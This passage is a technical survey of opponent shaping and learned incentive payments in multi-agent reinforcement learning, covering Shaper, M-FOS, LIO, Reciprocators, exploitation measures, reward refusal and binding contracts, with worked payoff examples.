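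An agent needs to remember what happened earlier in the episode, for example to respond to a defection. It also needs to remember how its partner's behaviour has changed between episodes, which shows how the partner is learning. Khan and colleagues tested this second kind of memory by having the partner stop learning after two episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shaper switched to exploiting the partner's fixed policy and got an average reward of −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version that lost its memory between episodes.

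Shaper observes what any player in the game would, and doesn't need the partner's parameters or learning rule. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the network's weights and move towards those that score best over a full trial. They compared it with M-FOS and with a memoryless agent based on the designer in *The Good Shepherd*. Each table cell gives the shaper's reward first and its naive partner's second.

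| Shaper | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Memoryless agent | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the grid version, agents collect coins that stand for cooperation or defection, and the mix they hold determines how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Shaper collected most of the defection coins early in the trial, leaving its partner with mainly cooperation coins. The partner learned to cooperate from the resulting rewards. Both agents received about four times as much reward as two naive learners. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Shaper's gains reduced its partner's reward.

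The training method made a large difference, with M-FOS earning 15.5 on the grid under evolution strategies but only 7.4 under PPO. Khan and colleagues' study also makes some of the earlier evidence from the Coin Game look weaker. They found that a trained shaper could hold back a new partner's learning just by reaching all the coins first. They also found that the positions of agents and coins often reveal what the agents have just done, so the memoryless agent did about as well as Shaper in that game (5.4 compared with 4.6).

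### Credit across parallel games

Evolution strategies use only the total score of each trial, which is wasteful when a trial contains thousands of moves. A policy gradient could assign credit to individual moves, but the usual formula is incorrect when the partner learns from many games at once, as most reinforcement learning agents do.

Suppose a partner plays 100 games in parallel and then updates its policy once on all of them. In one game, the shaper makes a move that lowers its reward by 1 but shifts the partner's update slightly, so that the shaper earns 0.02 more in each of the 100 games in the next episode. The move is worthwhile because it loses 1 and gains 2 in total. But an ordinary policy gradient uses a separate return for each game. In the game where the shaper made the move, that return includes the loss of 1 and a gain of only 0.02, so the gradient makes the move less likely.

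Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, derived a gradient that counts both effects correctly. With B parallel games, the credit for a move in one game is

(1/B) × [reward in the rest of that episode, in that game only + reward in all later episodes, summed over all B games]

The gradient then sums these contributions over the games instead of averaging them, so the signal does not vanish when B is large. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, and it needs no derivative of the partner's update and no access to the partner's policy or learning rule. They also show that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode and can therefore lose the signal about the partner's learning.

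Their agent, like Shaper, is a single network with a memory that spans many episodes, but it learns by this gradient instead of evolution strategies. They report that it significantly outperformed earlier model-free methods and learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including a grid game where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. The agent still updates only once per trial, after its partner has updated many times, so it still needs as much data as the meta-game requires.

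### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the meta-game to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open Google model with about two billion parameters, and each chose a move by producing a single token, such as "C" for cooperate. Both trained with PPO, which adjusted a small set of added weights.

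The naive player's prompt described the game and gave the last pair of moves. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of every outcome in the trial, which took the place of Shaper's recurrent memory. Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The naive player updated after every episode and the shaper only at the end of the trial, so each trial included five naive-player updates, compared with 100 for M-FOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

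Two naive players settled on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a payoff of 1 per round on this study's scale. Over five training runs, a shaper led its partner to outcomes the shaper could exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues report the same result in matching pennies and in Chicken, where going straight beats a player who swerves but is disastrous if both players do it. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its partner to outcomes better for both. These results show that shaping can work when the learner is a language model, although these models were small and chose between only two moves without writing out their reasoning first.

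### Would the meta-game suit payments?

All four methods influenced the partner only through moves in the game, so their success is not evidence that they could learn an incentive function. A shaper that learns by trial and error would have to explore different incentives as well as its own moves, and its mistakes would lower its own reward.

The meta-game objective is attractive for an incentivizer because it adds up costs and benefits over the recipient's whole course of learning. In the lever example, suppose the incentivizer pays 2 for each pull at full price over 100 updates. The recipient would pull about 73 times, leaving the incentivizer with about 580 after payments. Without payments, the recipient would pull about 27 times, and the incentivizer would get about 270. LIO with c = 1 would learn to pay nothing here, but a meta-game shaper that could pay would be scored on these totals,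 which favor paying. It would still need enough trials to find a useful payment.

### Repaying influence

Zhou and colleagues propose an agent called a Reciprocator, which learns by ordinary reinforcement learning during a single course of play, without a meta-game. It gives itself an extra reward for returning favours and harms. This is meant to raise a partner's returns after helpful actions and lower them after harmful ones, so that the partner learns to help rather than harm.

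The calculation starts with influence. Agent i's influence on agent j is the difference between the return j can expect after i's actual move and the return it could expect on average, given how i usually plays:

VIᵢ→ⱼ = Qⱼ(s, a) − average of Qⱼ over i's possible moves

Here Qⱼ is j's expected return from state s after all agents' actions a. The Reciprocator, r, keeps a running balance of the influence that each partner has had on it, minus its own influence on that partner:

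Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + VIᵢ→ᵣ − VIᵣ→ᵢ

The agent's extra reward at each step is the previous balance times its current influence on the partner, Bₜ₋₁ × VIᵣ→ᵢ. This reward is positive when the agent helps a partner that has helped it, or harms one that has harmed it.

For example, suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate half the time, and consider only immediate rewards. Cooperating gives the other player 2 more than defecting does, so cooperating puts the other's reward 1 above average and defecting puts it 1 below. If the partner cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance becomes 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round the Reciprocator gets an extra 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. That difference of 4 outweighs the 1 it would gain from the game by defecting. If it had cooperated while its partner defected, the balance would be −2 and the extra rewards would favour defecting.

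In the Prisoner's Dilemma with exact returns, Reciprocators earned between −1.03 and −1.06 against every type of partner, including naive learners, LOLA and M-FOS. M-FOS did only slightly better than the Reciprocator it played, earning −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. M-FOS generally did worse in Zhou and colleagues' runs than in the original ones, earning −0.65 instead of −0.51 against a naive learner and only drawing with LOLA.

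In the Coin Game, a Reciprocator led a PPO learner to leave more of the other player's coins alone than M-FOS did, and it needed only a fraction of the episodes. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 each over 32 steps, while LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies earned about 2. The Coin Game is an easy test, for the reasons Khan and colleagues give. Zhou and colleagues did not run the harder grid games because of the computation required.

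A Reciprocator can work without its partner's parameters or learning rule, but it must observe the full state and everyone's actions and rewards to estimate how its actions affect the partner's return. Someone also has to choose by hand how much weight to give the extra reward relative to the reward from the game.

Once a partner cooperates every time, cooperating no longer differs from its average behaviour, so its measured influence falls to zero. In a run against a naive learner, the Reciprocator then drifted back towards defecting until its partner began to defect too. This restored the extra reward and restarted the cycle.

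Reciprocators cannot give other agents rewards, because Zhou and colleagues wanted a method that needs no reward channel. LASE, which outscored LIO in Kong and colleagues' experiments, is similar but does give rewards, with larger ones for agents whose actions helped it. Neither method checks whether it changed the recipient's behaviour. Both rely on the recipient to do more of whatever was followed by a higher return.

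### Using only the direction of the response

In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a theorem about that kind of reliance. Their setting has a central planner and real incentives. Each agent i chooses a number xᵢ, such as how much electricity to use, and has a private cost that depends on everyone's choices. The planner adds a charge pᵢxᵢ, or a subsidy if pᵢ is negative, and wants the agents' choices to minimise a social cost Φ(x).

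If x*(p) is the equilibrium that the agents reach under charges p, the exact gradient of the social cost is

∇ₚ Φ(x*(p)) = (∂x*/∂p)ᵀ ∇Φ(x*)

The first factor describes how the agents respond to the charges, and the planner cannot calculate it without knowing their private costs. Vasileiou and colleagues simply leave it out and change the charges in proportion to the second factor:

p ← p + step × ∇Φ(x)

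Suppose a household wants to use 4 units and has a private cost of ½(x − 4)², while the planner wants it to use 1 and has Φ = ½(x − 1)². Under a charge p the household uses 4 − p, so the right charge is 3. With a step of 0.5, the planner raises the charge from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and so on towards 3. A household with twice the private cost, (x − 4)², uses 4 − p/2 and needs a charge of 6. The planner can reach that charge with the same rule, without knowing which household it faces, because the rule keeps raising the charge as long as the household uses too much.

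With one agent, this works because a higher charge always lowers use. With many agents who affect each other, a charge on one could have perverse effects on the rest. The proof rules this out with several conditions:

- Each agent's marginal cost depends strongly enough on its own choice, compared with the effects that agents have on one another. This ensures that every set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium.
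- The social cost is bowl-shaped (strongly convex), with its minimum inside the range of possible choices.
- If the charges stayed fixed, the agents' learning would converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.
- The planner's steps shrink faster than the agents' do, so the agents increasingly keep up with the charges.
- The planner knows a safe set of charges that contains the best ones, and rejects any update that would leave it.

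Under these conditions, the charges and the agents' choices both converge to the social optimum. The planner needs to observe only what the agents do, even while they are still learning. The guarantee covers any learning rule that meets the third condition, including best responses and gradient steps, but it does not establish how many rounds convergence takes. In simulations of a five-player network game and a two-player game, the method converged as predicted. When the planner changed the charges too quickly, it was responding to choices the agents were still adjusting, while changing them too slowly meant less progress in a limited time.

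These conditions exclude the games in the LIO experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, the advantage of cooperating is η_C − η_D − 1 whatever the agents do. An agent's marginal cost therefore does not depend on its own choice, and the equilibrium jumps from no cooperation to full cooperation when η_C − η_D passes 1. Full cooperation also lies at the edge of the range.

The planner also has to know how the social cost depends on the agents' actions. In Escape Room, it would need to know in advance that pulling the lever opens the door, whereas LIO learns this from its validation trajectories. Because Φ depends only on actions, it does not penalize the planner for large subsidies.

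## Who gains from the payments, and can the recipient refuse them?

Most results for LIO and related methods are totals of all the agents' returns. A total shows how well the group solved the game but not who ended up with the reward, because a payment adds to one agent's return exactly what it takes from another's. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) states explicitly that, in its model of one party paying another to act, the payments affect behaviour but cancel out of total welfare.

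In the two-agent Escape Room, the agents' combined reward is 9 whenever one pulls the lever and the other leaves, regardless of how much one pays the other.

| Payment for pulling the lever | Agent at the door | Agent at the lever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

An agent that never leaves the start position gets 0. In the first two rows, the agent at the lever would have done better to stay at the start position, even though the pair has the best possible score.

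### Why the payments stop

LIO's objective does not depend on how well the recipient does, so the incentivizer has a reason to pay only while payments still change the recipient's behavior.

In the lever example, raising the payment by 1 adds 0.0625 to the incentivizer's next return when the recipient pulls the lever half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it pulls 99% of the time. At that point, almost any cost weight lowers the payment.

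The recipient is slow to react because its own learning steps are also tiny at that point. If the payments stopped for good when it was pulling 99% of the time, it would take about 1,080 updates to return to pulling half the time, and it would lose about 1,030 in the process. An agent that learns from samples, as real ones do, also has to try staying put to discover that this is now better, and it tries this less often as its random exploration fades.

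In Yang and colleagues' asymmetric Escape Room, agent 2 worked the lever for a LIO partner, agent 1, and ended with an average return slightly below 0, while the pair's total return approached its maximum. When agent 1 was an ordinary learner that could not pay, agent 2 learned to stay put and got 0. Having a LIO partner therefore left agent 2 slightly worse off, while agent 1 went from a penalty at every step to nearly the full reward for leaving. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

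### A measure of exploitation

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a way to measure the problem. An agent's exploitation in a given training episode is

max(0, G_alone − G_LIO)

G_alone is what the agent earns when all the agents are independent actor-critic learners without payments. G_LIO is what it earns, including payments, when all the agents are LIO agents. The measure is zero for an agent that earns at least as much with LIO.

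The result depends on how well the independent learners do. In the ordinary Escape Room, they both head for the closed door and lose 1 each. A LIO agent that pulls the lever without receiving a reward from the other agent also loses 1, so the measure would show no exploitation, even though the agent could have earned 0 by staying put. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. The independent learners then stayed put and each earned 0.

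Two LIO agents with Yang and colleagues' default settings still divided the work. One collected the reward at the door. The other kept going to the lever after the payments had stopped, and its return fell below 0. Without payments, the two roles earn 1.1 and −1, for a total of 0.1, the highest possible in this game.

The measure is calculated separately for each episode, so it doesn't count what an agent received earlier. In the lever example, a recipient that gets 2 per pull gains about 1,030 while it goes from pulling half the time to pulling 99% of the time. If the payments then stopped, it would lose the same amount while it went back to pulling half the time. The measure would show exploitation in every episode of that return, although the recipient would be ahead overall until the end. An agent that kept pulling the lever indefinitely for nothing would eventually lose more than it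 had gained.

### Refusing a reward

LIO assumes that a recipient cannot reject an incentive. Chelărescu removed this assumption by giving each LIO agent an extra "reject reward" action, which discards whatever the other agent sends, though the sender still loses that amount. In the modified Escape Room, the exploitation and the cooperation both disappeared, and both agents ended up staying at the start with a return of 0. Chelărescu's explanation is that neither agent managed to offer the other a fair incentive.

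A fair payment was hard to find in this game because it had to be more than 1 to compensate the agent at the lever and less than 1.1 to leave the other agent with a gain. In the original game, any payment between 1 and 10 would have worked. The experiment therefore shows that agents that can refuse can fail to agree when there is almost nothing to share, but it provides little evidence about games where cooperation is worth more.

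It is also doubtful that the agents learned to refuse bad offers. LIO's incentives are never negative, so rejecting one cannot raise an agent's return in the current episode. Refusal could help only later, by keeping the agent from learning a habit that will go unrewarded or by pushing the giver to offer more. An ordinary learning rule misses these benefits for the same reason that it struggles to learn a "give-reward" action. The agents may simply have rejected rewards at random early in training. Rewards would then have been less effective while the givers gave up just as much to offer them, so the givers might have stopped. The thesis does not test this.

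It also describes the new action, rejecting a payment, inconsistently. In the formula, rejecting is an alternative to moving, so an agent could not pull the lever and reject the payment for it in the same step. But the conclusion describes an agent that rejects and moves in the same step.

The thesis is a short project by one student and covers only two-agent games. The student does not state how many runs produced each curve, and did not retune LIO for a door reward about a ninth of the original. The finding that payments lapse is credible because Yang and colleagues observed the same thing. The finding about refusal comes from a single experiment, and a different way of refusing might well have changed the result.

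### When the payer loses

In Cleanup, Chelărescu reports a return of about +100 for the LIO agent that cleaned the river and −60 for the one that collected the apples and paid for the cleaning. Independent actor-critic agents earned about +5 each. LIO therefore raised the pair's total return from about 10 to about 40 but left the payer about 65 worse off.

Payments cancel when the two agents' rewards are added together, so the pair must have collected about 40 apples, and nearly all of the cleaner's 100 must have come from the harvester. LIO's default settings allow one agent to pay another at most 100 per episode, so the harvester was apparently paying close to the maximum all the time.

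This is less surprising given LIO's tiny cost weight in Cleanup, which meant the harvester was barely penalized for payments in training. The thesis then deducted the full 100 from the harvester's return. The harvester's loss comes from this difference in accounting, not from anything the cleaner did. Chelărescu adds that the cleaner stopped cleaning whenever the harvester reduced its payments, so the two never settled into stable roles. The thesis notes that letting the recipient reject rewards would not have helped, because it doesn't stop a payer from overspending.

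The size of the loss again depends on the independent learners. Gemp and colleagues found that independent learners could come close to the maximum on LIO's small Cleanup map. If two of them had shared 40 apples equally, the payer's shortfall would have been 80 instead of 65, even if the LIO agents had behaved the same way.

The Escape Room and Cleanup results show a tradeoff in setting LIO's cost weight. A weight low enough to keep the payments going may let the payer give away more than it gains, but one high enough to restrain the payer also cuts the payments once the recipient has learned its role.

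### Recipients that keep exploring or look ahead

Yang and colleagues' proposal to keep some actions random throughout training would also give the incentivizer a reason to keep paying, since its partner could still take a wrong action at any time. But a payment for the right action may not make up for what the recipient loses by taking it. Yang and colleagues' default settings for the two-agent Escape Room already keep 10% of actions random, and in the thesis the agent at the lever still went unpaid.

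Chelărescu proposes a recipient that learns when to refuse the same way a LIO agent learns what to give, by differentiating through its own next update. Nobody has tested this. It would address the delay, but the recipient would also have to predict the giver's behaviour, because accepting a payment is a mistake only if later payments will fall short. Looking one update ahead is probably not enough for that, since a giver may keep paying for thousands of episodes before it stops.

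Work on opponent shaping gives some reason to expect that foresight on both sides would help. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents which anticipate how others learn can extort naive learners into unfair cooperation. A LIO recipient is a naive learner because its policy update ignores how the giver will respond. Lu and colleagues point out that a victim who understood that the extorter can change its policy could in principle overcome the extortion by punishing the extorter. Their M-FOS agents exploited naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated with each other. However, these agents influenced each other through their moves and had no payments to accept or refuse.

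A recipient could also reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of methods that let agents change one another's rewards, lists this as an open problem. Trust also matters because a dishonest agent can misuse the incentive channel, as *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed with simulated robots.

### Payments agreed in advance

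In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a binding contract before the game begins. The contract specifies which actions or states trigger a transfer of reward, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can then act as they like, but they cannot withdraw from the transfers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such contract makes any player who defects pay the other 1.5. If only one player defects, both end up with −1.5. Mutual cooperation still gives −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Both players gain by signing, and no reward changes hands as long as both cooperate.

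Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, reach the same payoffs by letting agents trade shares in each other's future rewards. A trade goes through only if both agents want it. They present this as an answer to LIO's assumption that recipients cannot refuse. If each player holds half of the other's rewards, one-sided defection again gives both −1.5. In this game, any share above a third makes cooperation the better choice.

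In experiments by Kölle and colleagues, consent alone did not produce cooperation. Two agents learned to defect when they had to decide anew each round whether to share, but learned to cooperate, after first drifting towards defection, when their holdings carried over. In a three-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean when the agents shared rewards, while LIO agents found no clear division of work. Kölle and colleagues see no obvious way to exploit others through shares, but they did not test this against an agent that tried.

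DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues compared with LIO, uses a fixed rule for exchanging rewards, so it has no learned payment that could fade. Its weakness is that agents can ignore the rule. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that withholds its reports mostly hurts itself, because it loses the benefits of the exchange. False reports are more serious, since they can impose penalties on agents that did nothing wrong.

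Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough choice of contracts and full information, every equilibrium reaches the highest possible total reward. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, their training method achieved a much higher total than independent learners in nearly every game. Someone still had to design the form of the contracts by hand, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup.

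The theorem also shows that the right to refuse may be worth little. The proposer can ask for a fee on signing, and it will set the fee so high that the others are indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could charge 1. The other player would then end up with −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer with 0. The total is still −2, as when both get −1. Nobody is exploited by Chelărescu's measure, but the proposer takes the whole gain. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this, because the equilibria may then no longer reach the best total. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want a fairer split limit how much agents can transfer, though this may lower the total.
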